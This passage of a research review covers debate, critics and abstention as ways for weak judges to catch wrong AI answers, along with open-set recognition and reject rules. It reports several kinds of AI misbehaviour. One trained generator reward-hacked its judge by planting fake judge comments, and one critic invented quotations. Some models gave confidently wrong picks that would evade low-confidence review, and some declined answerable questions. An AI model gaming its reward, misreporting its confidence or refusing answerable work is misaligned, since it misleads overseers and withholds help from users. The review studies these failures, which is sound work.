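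None of these figures measures how often debates would end in the right answer when that answer may be missing. Suppose a quarter of debates don't include the right answer, and judges pick it in 84% of the rest. Then only 63% of all debates end with the right answer, and every debate without it ends in false acceptance.

### Ruling on one answer

In a proposer-critic debate, one model proposes an answer, another assesses it without having to defend a rival answer, and the judge decides whether the proposed answer is right. Either 398 is right or it is wrong, so one side always has a true claim to argue for, as in the yes-or-no questions of the original theorem. The critic can argue that 398 is wrong because the product must be divisible by 3, even if it hasn't worked out that the correct answer is 408.

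In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer, and both could lose. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, so the debate didn't depend on hidden information. For comparison, the researchers also had the proposer argue for its answer without a critic.

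The experiments covered five pairings of a stronger model, which acted as both proposer and critic, with a weaker judge. The main measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how much the critic improved macro-F1, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves rather than just summarising what the debaters said.

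| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic (%) | Judge checked, with critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

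The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings but not in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

In the three pairings that gained, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. They rejected right answers about as often as before, so the critic did more than make them cautious. This is direct evidence about cases where the right answer is absent, because when a proposal was wrong, the judge had no right answer to choose. A large minority of the proposals were probably wrong, since the stronger models solved only 60% to 74% of the problems when working alone.

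In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. These differences seem to matter, but with only five pairings they are hard to separate from general ability, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

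When the critic made mistakes, it mostly approved wrong answers rather than inventing objections. This may be partly because the same model proposed the answer and criticised it. If the model calculates 17 × 24 as 398, its copy may well make the same error, and the judge will then see both copies support the wrong answer.

The judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement, so one independent criticism may be enough for judging finished answers. But the experiment didn't train any models on the verdicts, and every task had an answer that a program could check.

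### Training with a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems to play both the generator, which solves the problem, and the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times and was not itself trained. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the solution, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

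A wrong solution earns nothing under this rule if the judge always rejects it, even if every other attempt was worse. Developers can lose this benefit if they then use group-relative rewards, which would favour the wrong solution that fooled the judge most often.

Without a critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted fake comments attributed to the judge or another debater, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

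Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic made up about 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training with an answer key. Sustaining accuracy probably matters more than reaching a higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

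The method worked only after the team limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But a short limit leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

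This critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, so it has an incentive to attack correct answers too. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded under any version of the prompt. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the problem. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge more reliable, whereas replies had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

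Kenton and colleagues also had the judge choose between two solutions to the same problem, giving the winner 1 and the loser 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one. But the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Some pairs must have contained two wrong solutions, one of which still earned the full reward, but the team doesn't report these pairs separately. They attribute the result to the judge's preference for qualities other than correctness.

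Preliminary debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and may have done worse. The paper gives no details, so it is unclear whether the judge declared a draw when both arguments were bad, when both were good, or when it was unsure.

### A test with two wrong answers

There appear to be no published experiments that deliberately assign wrong answers to both debaters, although someone may have tried it informally. Researchers could run one with the existing QuALITY questions, each of which has one right option and three wrong ones. In some debates, one debater would defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. In others, both would defend wrong answers to the same question. The debaters, stories and length limits would stay the same.

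Some judges would have to pick a winner, while others could also answer "neither". None of them should know how often the right answer is missing. If judges answered "neither" in 70% of debates between two wrong answers and in 10% of debates that included the right one, debate would be helping them notice when the right answer was missing. If the figures were 70% and 65%, they would only be reluctant to choose. A third group should see the two answers without a debate, to show whether the arguments make judges better at rejecting both or more confident in one of them. A fourth should judge a single wrong answer after hearing from a critic, to compare this kind of debate with debate between two answers.

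Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. In a debate between two wrong answers, both debaters might drift towards the correct answer. Researchers should therefore test two sets of instructions, one requiring debaters to keep to their assigned answers and one allowing them to say that both are wrong. The transcripts would show whether each side exposes the other's error and whether either debater mentions the missing answer.

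Assigning answers would still leave out an important case, in which debaters sincerely believe their wrong answers, because debaters who have read the story know that they are defending something false. A model may hold such a belief when it can't solve a problem, so researchers could study this case by letting debaters choose their own answers to problems that the model almost never solves. Judges might often reject both answers when they are assigned but rarely when debaters choose them, because debaters who share a mistake can't point it out.

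## How do recognition systems detect an input that fits no known class?

Image classifiers also have to choose from a list. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs that is then given a photo of a fox. The classifier can output only "cat" or "dog", so it will probably call the fox a dog.

In open-set recognition, a system must either assign an input to one of the classes it has learned or reject it as unknown. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) states the underlying assumption that some classes are missing from the training data but can appear when people use the model. An input should not be rejected just because it looks unusual. Tamang and colleagues contrast a fox, which belongs to no known class, with a dog wearing a raincoat against a dark background, which is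 unlike the training photos but is still a dog.

### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, gave the first formal definition of the problem in 2013. It started with classifiers that separate classes by a flat boundary. If the boundary has dogs on one side and birds and frogs on the other, the classifier labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, including a raccoon whose features are far from those of any dog in the training data.

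They call the region far from the training examples "open space", and define open-space risk as

volume of open space labelled "dog" / total volume labelled "dog"

Open-space risk is the share of the volume labelled "dog" that lies far from any known dog. If 90% of that volume is far from known dogs, the risk is 0.9. One method adds a second boundary on the far side of the dogs to limit how far the label extends. Moving the two boundaries closer together lowers the risk but may exclude unusual dogs, so the method minimises a weighted sum of open-space risk and errors on the training data.

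Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, point out that adding an "other" class works for things developers already know they want to ignore, but that nobody can collect examples of every unknown object.

### Why the classifier can be 99% sure that a fox is a dog

A neural network gives each class a raw score and then converts the scores into probabilities, usually with the softmax function:

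P(dog) = exp(dog score) / (exp(dog score) + exp(cat score))

The probabilities must add up to 100% over the known classes, so they show only how the classes compare with each other. Here are three invented photos. The last column gives the energy, another measure computed from the raw scores.

| Photo | Dog score | Cat score | Top probability (%) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a dog | 10 | 5 | 99.3 | −10.0 |
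| Fox | 3 | −2 | 99.3 | −3.0 |
| Dog that looks like a cat | 10 | 10 | 50.0 | −10.7 |

The fox gets the same probability as the clear dog because the two scores differ by five points in both cases. A rule that rejects any photo with a top probability below 90% would accept the fox and reject the ambiguous dog. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* says that "uncertain is not unknown", and a system can assign a high probability to an input that fits none of its classes.

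A real network can assign nearly the same top probability to an input that fits no known class as to one that does. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives the example of a network whose top probability was 1.0 for an image from a known class and 0.99 for a photo of a house number, which belonged to none. The energies, which are calculated from the network's raw scores, were −11.19 and −7.11, so the raw scores differed much more than the probabilities did.

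### Thresholds on probabilities and raw scores

The standard baseline rejects an input when the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. This catches unknown inputs for which the classifier splits probability among several classes. Bendale and Boult regard this as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and found it only weakly effective at rejecting the latter. It also fails on "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which researchers have constructed to receive a very high probability for some class.

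One alternative is to apply the threshold to the highest raw score. In the invented example, any threshold between 3 and 10 rejects the fox and keeps both dogs. Energy uses all the raw scores together. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula as

energy = −*T* log(exp(score₁/*T*) + exp(score₂/*T*) + …)

where *T* is a constant, often 1. Higher energy means that the input is more likely to be unknown, so the fox's −3.0 counts against it.

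These methods work only if unknown inputs tend to get lower raw scores. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. As with reward models, adding the same amount to every score for an input changes neither the probabilities nor the training penalty. A fox could also resemble a dog closely enough to get a dog score of 10, and then all three thresholds would accept it.

### Distances and extreme values

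Bendale and Boult proposed OpenMax, which uses the pattern of raw scores across all classes. A photo of a hammerhead shark normally produces high scores for other sharks and large fish as well, and low scores for birds and baseballs. A fooling image may produce a high hammerhead score without the rest of this pattern.

The method first averages the score patterns of each class's correctly classified training images. It then measures how far each of these images is from its class average and fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiment). The fitted distribution gives the probability that a new image is too far from a class average to belong to that class.

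OpenMax uses these probabilities to reduce the ten highest class scores, and the total amount removed becomes the score of a new class called "unknown". Suppose an image scores 10 for dog and 0 for cat, but its pattern is so unusual for a dog that the method removes 70% of the dog score. The scores are now 3 for dog, 0 for cat and 7 for unknown, and softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 98%. The method rejects an image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

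Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax, their method for rejecting unknown inputs, on a network trained to sort photos into 1,000 categories. The test set had 50,000 images from those categories, 15,000 from other categories and 15,000 made to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than the network did when it rejected images whose top probability fell below the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network did with no rejection. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that differs only slightly from a known one, such as another species of shark.

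### Training on examples of unknowns

Developers can also collect inputs from outside the known classes and train the classifier to give them low confidence or high energy. It is difficult to choose examples that resemble what the system will encounter later. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Known Meets Unknown* that artificially generated unknowns may also differ from real ones.

One solution is to train on unlabelled data from the place where the system will work. *HOpenCls* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for aerial images that record many wavelengths of light. An ordinary classifier labelled buildings with red roofs as bare soil or meadow, because "red roof" wasn't one of its classes. Unlabelled images of the area contain such roofs, but they also contain the known classes, so the training method must keep the classifier from learning to reject those too.

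Developers should then test the detector on unknowns it did not train on. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does this with a system that identifies which language model is running a coding agent. The researchers registered 16 models, used four others to develop the detector, and tested it on four more. Its accuracy was about 80%, balanced between identifying registered models and rejecting unregistered ones.

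### Do better classifiers reject unknowns better?

In 2021, it seemed that many of these methods might be unnecessary. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared image classifiers' accuracy on known classes with their ability to separate known inputs from unknown ones. The correlation between the two was 0.95 on the standard small datasets. Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't.

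Vaze and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers more thoroughly and rejected an input as unknown when its highest raw class score was low. This simple method beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks, possibly because better classifiers are also better calibrated, which makes low confidence a more reliable sign that an input is unknown.

Detection can fail when an unknown input closely resembles a known class, such as an aircraft variant missing from the training data. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (May 2026), Chen, Xiao and Fang measured the share of such images that the system accepted as known, among those to which the classifier gave a top probability of at least 90%. This share matters when people review only low-confidence cases, because they would not see these images.

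One experiment on aircraft photos replaced an older image encoder, the part of the network that extracts features, with a stronger one, DINOv2. The share of known aircraft that the system accepted and identified correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But the share of confidently classified unknowns that it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%, even though its threshold was strict enough to reject 48% of the known aircraft.

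The comparison used default thresholds instead of thresholds that made both systems reject the same share of known aircraft, so part of the increase may come from a looser threshold in the stronger system. The increase is also consistent with the 2021 finding, which concerns all unknown images. A better encoder can separate most unknowns from the known classes and still make the classifier more confident about the few that closely resemble a known class.

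*Beyond Proposals* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. On a dataset of bird species, DINOv3, the strongest of several encoders, detected unknown species best overall. However, it had learned from a huge outside collection of images that may have included the "unknown" birds. Vaze and colleagues had the same problem with one network that had trained on some of the supposedly unknown categories. Such results may overstate how well a system detects something truly new.

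### Asking whether the chosen class fits

Chen and colleagues propose checking the class the classifier picked instead of applying one threshold to a general score. If the classifier picks "C-47", their method checks whether the image is close enough to training photos of the C-47, whether it is closer to them than to photos of other aircraft, whether most of its nearest neighbours are C-47s, and whether the centre of the C-47 class is clearly the nearest. Only the weakest result counts, so a good result on one check can't make up for failing another.

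The method combines this with a measure of how much of the image's features falls outside the usual patterns of known images. An earlier method, ViM, relies on the same kind of evidence. The table shows the share of confident unknowns that each method accepted when all three rejected the same share of known images.

| Images | Known images rejected (%) | Threshold on top probability (%) | ViM (%) | New method (%) |
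|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41 | 26.1 | 24.6 | 19.8 |
| Aircraft | 70 | 32.6 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| Hard ImageNet classes | 24 | 84.7 | 36.0 | 33.6 |

The new method did best on all three, but its lead over ViM is small, and ViM accepted slightly fewer unknowns overall on the aircraft and ImageNet tests. The tradeoff is also poor, since an aircraft classifier that rejects 70% of the aircraft it knows would be of little use. If an unknown aircraft has the same features as a known one, no check on those features can separate them.

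### Measuring detection

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes three kinds of error that an open-set system can make in tasks such as face recognition. The system can accept a stranger as someone on file (false acceptance), reject someone on file (false rejection), or match someone on file to the wrong name (misidentification). As with eyewitnesses, a stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

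Researchers often use AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen known input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Another measure sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of known inputs, then reports the share of unknown inputs it also accepts.

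These measures can make the same system look very different. On the bird photos, Chen and colleagues' baseline with DINOv2 had an AUROC of 0.85, which sounds good. At its default threshold, it rejected 24% of known birds and accepted 16% of all unknown birds, but 44% of those classified with confidence. Keeping 95% of the known birds would have meant accepting 82% of the unknown ones.

AUROC also ignores how common unknown inputs are, which matters here as it does for checkers of sampled answers. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of known inputs and 5% of unknown ones. If 10% of all inputs are unknown, unknown inputs make up less than 1% of those it accepts, but if 90% are unknown, they make up a third. Erlygin and colleagues therefore include the expected share of unknown inputs when they estimate how likely a decision is to be wrong.

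The number of known classes also affects detection. *CAPTA* (2026) tests another system for identifying the model behind an AI agent, using 25 models. With five known models and 20 unknown, the system detected at least 95.5% of the unknown ones. With 20 known and five unknown, it detected 89.9% while aiming to reject no more than 5% of the known ones. This is probably because an unknown model is more likely to resemble a known one when there are more of them.

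Similarity often matters more than the number of unknown classes. Scheirer and colleagues had proposed measuring a problem's difficulty by its "openness":

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

In one standard benchmark, a classifier learns four classes and researchers then test it with either 10 or 50 unknown ones. Openness, which rises with the share of test classes that are unknown, is 33% in the first case and 63% in the second, yet Vaze and colleagues got almost identical results. Choosing unknown classes that resembled the known ones made a much bigger difference.

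### A new input and an incomplete list

A classifier with two fixed classes, cat and dog, has to detect a new kind of input, such as a fox. A judge of AI answers gets a new list of options with each question, and the list may lack the right answer even when the question is ordinary, such as 17 × 24. A detector that looks for unusual questions would miss this, and it might also reject an unfamiliar question whose right answer is on the list.

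Some open-set systems can handle a changing list of classes. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2026) includes a task where the system must identify which known author wrote a text, or that none did, and the known authors are new at each test. Each new author comes with writing samples, so the system can measure how close a text is to them. The answer 398 has no collection of correct examples to compare it with, so a method such as OpenMax, which needs an average for every class, cannot be used.

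The closest match to the judge's task is ZeroPoint, a small model that Marín (2026) released in November. It reads a text and a list of options, such as a customer's request and the departments that might handle it, then picks one option or rejects them all.

ZeroPoint gives each option a "depth", a number that rises with how well the option fits. The option's weight is exp(depth/0.258) − 1, and rejecting the list always has a weight of about 92. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. An option with a depth of 2 has a weight of about 2,300, so if it is the only one that fits, the model picks it with a probability of 96%. When no option fits, a typical depth is 0.037, which gives a weight of 0.15. With three such options, the model rejects the list with a probability of more than 99%. For every question, an option needs a depth of at least 1.17 to be more likely than rejection.

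Subtracting 1 keeps useless options from adding up, since an option with a depth of zero has no weight. In Rho and Lee's outside-option model, by contrast, every extra bad answer lowers the chance of rejection. ZeroPoint doesn't entirely avoid this problem because its depths never quite reach zero. On requests to a digital assistant, it made the correct decision 90.5% of the time with 20 options and 68.2% with 150. Other effects of long lists, such as a greater number of plausible options, probably contributed to the drop.

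### Learning from lists that lack the answer

Marín removed the correct option from 30% of ZeroPoint's training lists and trained the model to reject the remaining options. To find out how much this mattered, Marín kept the part of the model that processes the text fixed and trained different versions of the final layer. One used ZeroPoint's fixed weight for rejection. Another learned rejection as an extra class from the same data. A third was trained only on lists that contained the correct option, and it rejected a list when the top probability was too low.

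| Final layer | Ranked the right option first (%) | Correct decisions (%) | Confident picks when no option was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight for rejection | 76.0 | 69.7 | 5.2 |
| Learned rejection class | 75.9 | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| No training on lists without the answer | 75.9 | 61.3 | 28.9 |

The three versions ranked options equally well, but the one that never trained on lists without the correct answer was much worse at deciding whether to accept any option. Almost all of the 8.4-point gain in correct decisions came from training on those lists, since the learned rejection class did as well as the fixed weight. Developers can make such lists wherever they have an answer key.

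An earlier prototype suggests that the design can still matter. It was tested on support tickets whose correct departments Marín had never removed from the lists during training. On these tickets, the learned rejection class was no better than chance at telling complete lists from incomplete ones (AUROC 0.47), while the fixed weight reached 0.67. The learned class may have learned which departments tended to be missing rather than how to check whether any option fitted.

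### Detecting one problem and missing the other

Marín also tested the two problems separately. In some cases, the input was a film review or a newsgroup post instead of a support ticket, so it was foreign to the task. In others, the input was an ordinary ticket, but the right department was missing from the list. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of case from tickets whose right department was listed.

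| Detector | Unrelated text | Right department missing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar texts | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Prototype with a fixed weight | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ZeroPoint as released | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The distance detector identified unrelated texts perfectly but did no better than guessing at detecting when the right department was missing. The prototype was better at detecting a missing department than at identifying unrelated texts. A system that reliably detects strange inputs may therefore be useless for detecting that the correct answer to an ordinary question is missing from the options.

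The released ZeroPoint model probably failed to detect missing departments because it often failed to recognise the right department even when it was listed, ranking it first only 24% of the time. After further training on 1,000 labelled tickets, the model ranked the right department first 40% of the time, and its AUROC for detecting missing departments rose from 0.51 to 0.71.

Much larger models also did poorly. Marín gave several of them 300 tickets to sort, with "None of these" as an option. The right department was on the list for half of the tickets. Always choosing "None of these" would have scored 50%, but none of the 12 systems tested scored above 23%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18.7%, so it rejected at most 56 of the 150 lists that lacked the right department. This is a rare result for such a recent model with the right option removed, though the task was sorting tickets, not answering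 exam questions.

Some of these errors may be reasonable choices, because the remaining departments were often close to the right one and a customer's problem might belong in either. Claude Opus 5.5 made the correct decision 92.7% of the time on a test of mostly everyday requests that also included lists without a right option.

When the right department for a ticket was missing from the options, GPT-6.1 Sol picked a wrong one with a stated confidence of at least 90% for 66% of tickets, compared with 0.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. An overseer who reviews only low-confidence decisions would catch nearly all of Claude's wrong picks but miss most of GPT's.

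Deleting the right answer may also produce easier lists than those a judge is given in practice. When a model fails a hard problem several times, its wrong answers may all look convincing, just as an unknown aircraft can resemble a known one. Developers who train a judge on lists with the right answer deleted should therefore also test it on real failed attempts, including some from models whose outputs were not in its training data.

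## When should a judge reject every option, and what does rejection cost?

A judge who suspects that the right answer is missing can rarely be certain, so someone has to decide how sure the judge must be before choosing an option. C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under this rule, the required confidence depends on the benefit of a right choice and the harm of a wrong one.

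### Chow's rule

Suppose a right choice gains *c* points, a wrong one loses *w*, and abstaining scores 0. If the judge's favourite candidate has a chance *p* of being right, choosing it earns on average

*pc* − (1 − *p*)*w*

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

*p* > *w* / (*c* + *w*)

If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, the judge should choose a candidate whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong choice does three times as much harm, the candidate should be more than 75% likely to be right, and at nine times as much harm, more than 90%.

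Textbooks often write the rule differently. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a smaller loss *d*, and the classifier rejects when its top probability is at most 1 − *d*. The two versions are equivalent. Compared with a right choice, abstaining loses *c* points and an error loses *c* + *w*, so *d* = *c*/(*c* + *w*) and 1 − *d* is the threshold above.

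The judge only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, chances of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Chow assumed the probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that his rule does poorly when the estimates are far off.

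Abstaining is rarely worth exactly zero. If it is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes (*w* + *a*)/(*c* + *w*). *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) interprets the reward for abstaining as the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the question to someone else. A good fallback raises the threshold. If the rejected case would only sit in a queue while a customer waits, *a* is negative and the threshold falls.

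### When the list may be incomplete

A judge choosing from a list can be wrong because the right answer is missing or because the judge picks the wrong candidate when it is there. The chance of a right choice is therefore

*p* = P(right answer on the list) × P(judge picks it, if it is there)

Suppose the right answer is on the list 70% of the time, and the judge picks it 90% of the time when it is. Then *p*, the chance that the judge's choice is right, is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If a right choice earns 1 point (*c* = 1) and a wrong one loses 3 (*w* = 3), the threshold is 0.75, so the judge should abstain. A judge who forgets that the list may be incomplete will estimate a 90% chance of being right, choose an option, and expect to earn 0.6 points. The true average is 0.63 − 3 × 0.37, a loss of 0.48 points.

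The list would have to contain the right answer at least 83% of the time for this judge to choose an option. If the list contained it less than 75% of the time, even a judge who always picked the right answer when it was there should abstain, unless they could also tell when it was missing.

Probabilities that sum to 100% over the listed candidates give only the second factor. The first must come from another source, such as the success rate of the model that wrote the candidates. Checking the candidates can then change the estimate greatly, as the divisibility test does for 398, 418 and 428. A detection score of the kind used for unknown classes could also help, once converted into a probability.

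A penalty for rejecting every option can reverse the decision. If the penalty is 0.5 points, the judge with a 63% chance of choosing correctly should choose, because an expected loss of 0.48 is slightly better. This is a good reason to keep the penalty small, because a large one will lead even a perfectly rational judge to approve candidates that are quite likely to be wrong.

### Errors and coverage

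Coverage is the share of cases in which the judge chooses an option. A stricter threshold reduces both errors and coverage. *Classification with Reject Option* describes how researchers plot the error rate against the rejection rate to show this trade-off.

At a threshold of 75%, the judge's choices in the cases closest to it are right 75% of the time. Rejecting 100 more of these choices prevents 25 errors and gives up 75 right answers, which balances exactly if an error does three times as much harm as losing a right answer. A judge with a well-chosen threshold will therefore reject many right answers, so finding that most of the answers it rejected near the threshold were right doesn't show that it is too cautious.

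In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on 500 short factual questions. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability. A program outside the model kept only the answers whose probability was above a threshold. The table restates Moon's averages per 1,000 questions and adds a score of +1 for each right answer and −3 for each wrong one.

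| Threshold (%) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Left for someone else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 327 | 133 | 540 | −72 |
| 75 | 139 | 31 | 830 | 46 |
| 90 | 36 | 4 | 960 | 24 |

The 75% threshold does best, as Chow's rule predicts for these costs, but people or better models still have to answer 830 of the 1,000 questions. The result also depends on suitable labelled examples. When Moon fitted the probabilities on one set of questions and applied the fit to questions about more obscure facts, the 75% threshold did worse than answering no questions.

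A low rejection rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) cites a study in which a model filled in a clinical registry from medical records and could decline any question. It declined about 1% of the time, and seldom on the questions where it was least accurate. Staff had little extra work, but the option to decline prevented few of the model's errors.

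### Do models follow a stated rule?

Developers could try to avoid the outside program by putting the scores in the prompt. In Moon's main experiment, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and abstaining earned a stated amount between 0 and 1. That amount is also the threshold of confidence below which a model should abstain. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but their abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points.

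Moon then added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 0.75, the average abstention rate jumped from 20% to 91%. But with this line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 points. The way the prompt offered abstention affected the models far more than the value of abstaining did. An overseer who saw only the 91% might have thought the models were carefully following the rule.

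A judge who declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9. Models made this kind of inconsistent decision on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one model version did so on 40%. Misjudging how likely their answers were to be right can't fully explain this, because the models' decisions still barely followed the threshold when Moon told them that probability. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly.

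Better-known models have a similar problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right, yet abstention rates hardly changed. The team also decided for each model when to abstain, by applying Chow's rule to its stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's penalty-adjusted score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

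All these scores are still below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The rule can't correct for a judge's overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points.

Models seem to use their confidence when they abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested this on 1,000 questions after warning models that some might have no correct option, although every question had one. Models may thus decline roughly the right questions but use the wrong threshold. Moon cites one test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%, and another in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose but still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. This fits Kim and Jung's finding that the wording of the instruction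 mattered more than the penalty.

A low abstention rate can be reasonable. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared scoring schemes from education on 31 models and found that GPT-5 models rarely abstained under negative marking, while the older Command-R+ often did. On a four-option question, negative marking gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away a third of a point for a wrong one, so answering lowers the expected score only if the chosen option has less than a 25% chance of being right. If the right answer is certainly on the list, the best option always has at least a 25% chance, and a rational test-taker never needs to abstain. The GPT-5 models' behaviour is therefore reasonable on those tests, and becomes a mistake only when the right answer may be missing, because every option's chance can then fall below 25%.

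The same paper describes elimination scoring, in which a model marks every option it judges wrong. This would suit incomplete lists better, since a judge could eliminate every option to report that none is right. But every question in the comparison had a right answer among its options, so eliminating them all was always a mistake. Llama 3.1 tended not to eliminate options.

### Abstaining because the option is there

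Offering an option to abstain can also make models decline questions they could answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic questions whose answer was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One response included an explanation that the model would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

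When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right. The team concludes that the models had abstained on questions they could answer. That is only partly convincing, because guessing would have scored 50%. A 66% chance of being right justifies answering if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, but if an error does three times as much harm, the models were right to abstain.

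The effect almost disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the same models chose "Unknown" no more than 7.4% of the time. Abstention rates clearly depend on the format, so developers can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of task will hold on another.

Rath found a more severe version in small models that learn from larger ones. Developers often want such a model to decline when a question lacks the necessary information, so Rath added examples of declining to SmolLM2-1.7B's training data, where they made up 1% to 7% of the total. Rath then gave the model school science questions that all had a right answer, with "Cannot be determined" as an extra option. The original model chose that option 14% of the time, and the retrained versions chose it 63% to 95% of the time. Without the extra option, most of the retrained versions were about as accurate as the original, so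 they still knew the science but had learned to choose the extra option too often.

Pairing each unanswerable training question with an answerable version didn't teach Rath's model when to decline, whereas Marín's ZeroPoint learned to reject incomplete lists with no loss in ranking. ZeroPoint was built for the task and trained on many different lists, while Rath's examples of declining came from a single bias test with a fixed format. When Rath varied the format, the model stopped declining needlessly, but it also lost the original model's justified refusals.

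*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) is designed to distinguish skill at detecting a missing answer from reluctance to choose. Each question appears twice, once with the right answer and once with another wrong answer in its place, so the number of options stays the same. The paper counts abstaining on the first version and choosing an option on the second as separate types of error.

### Rewarding abstention in training

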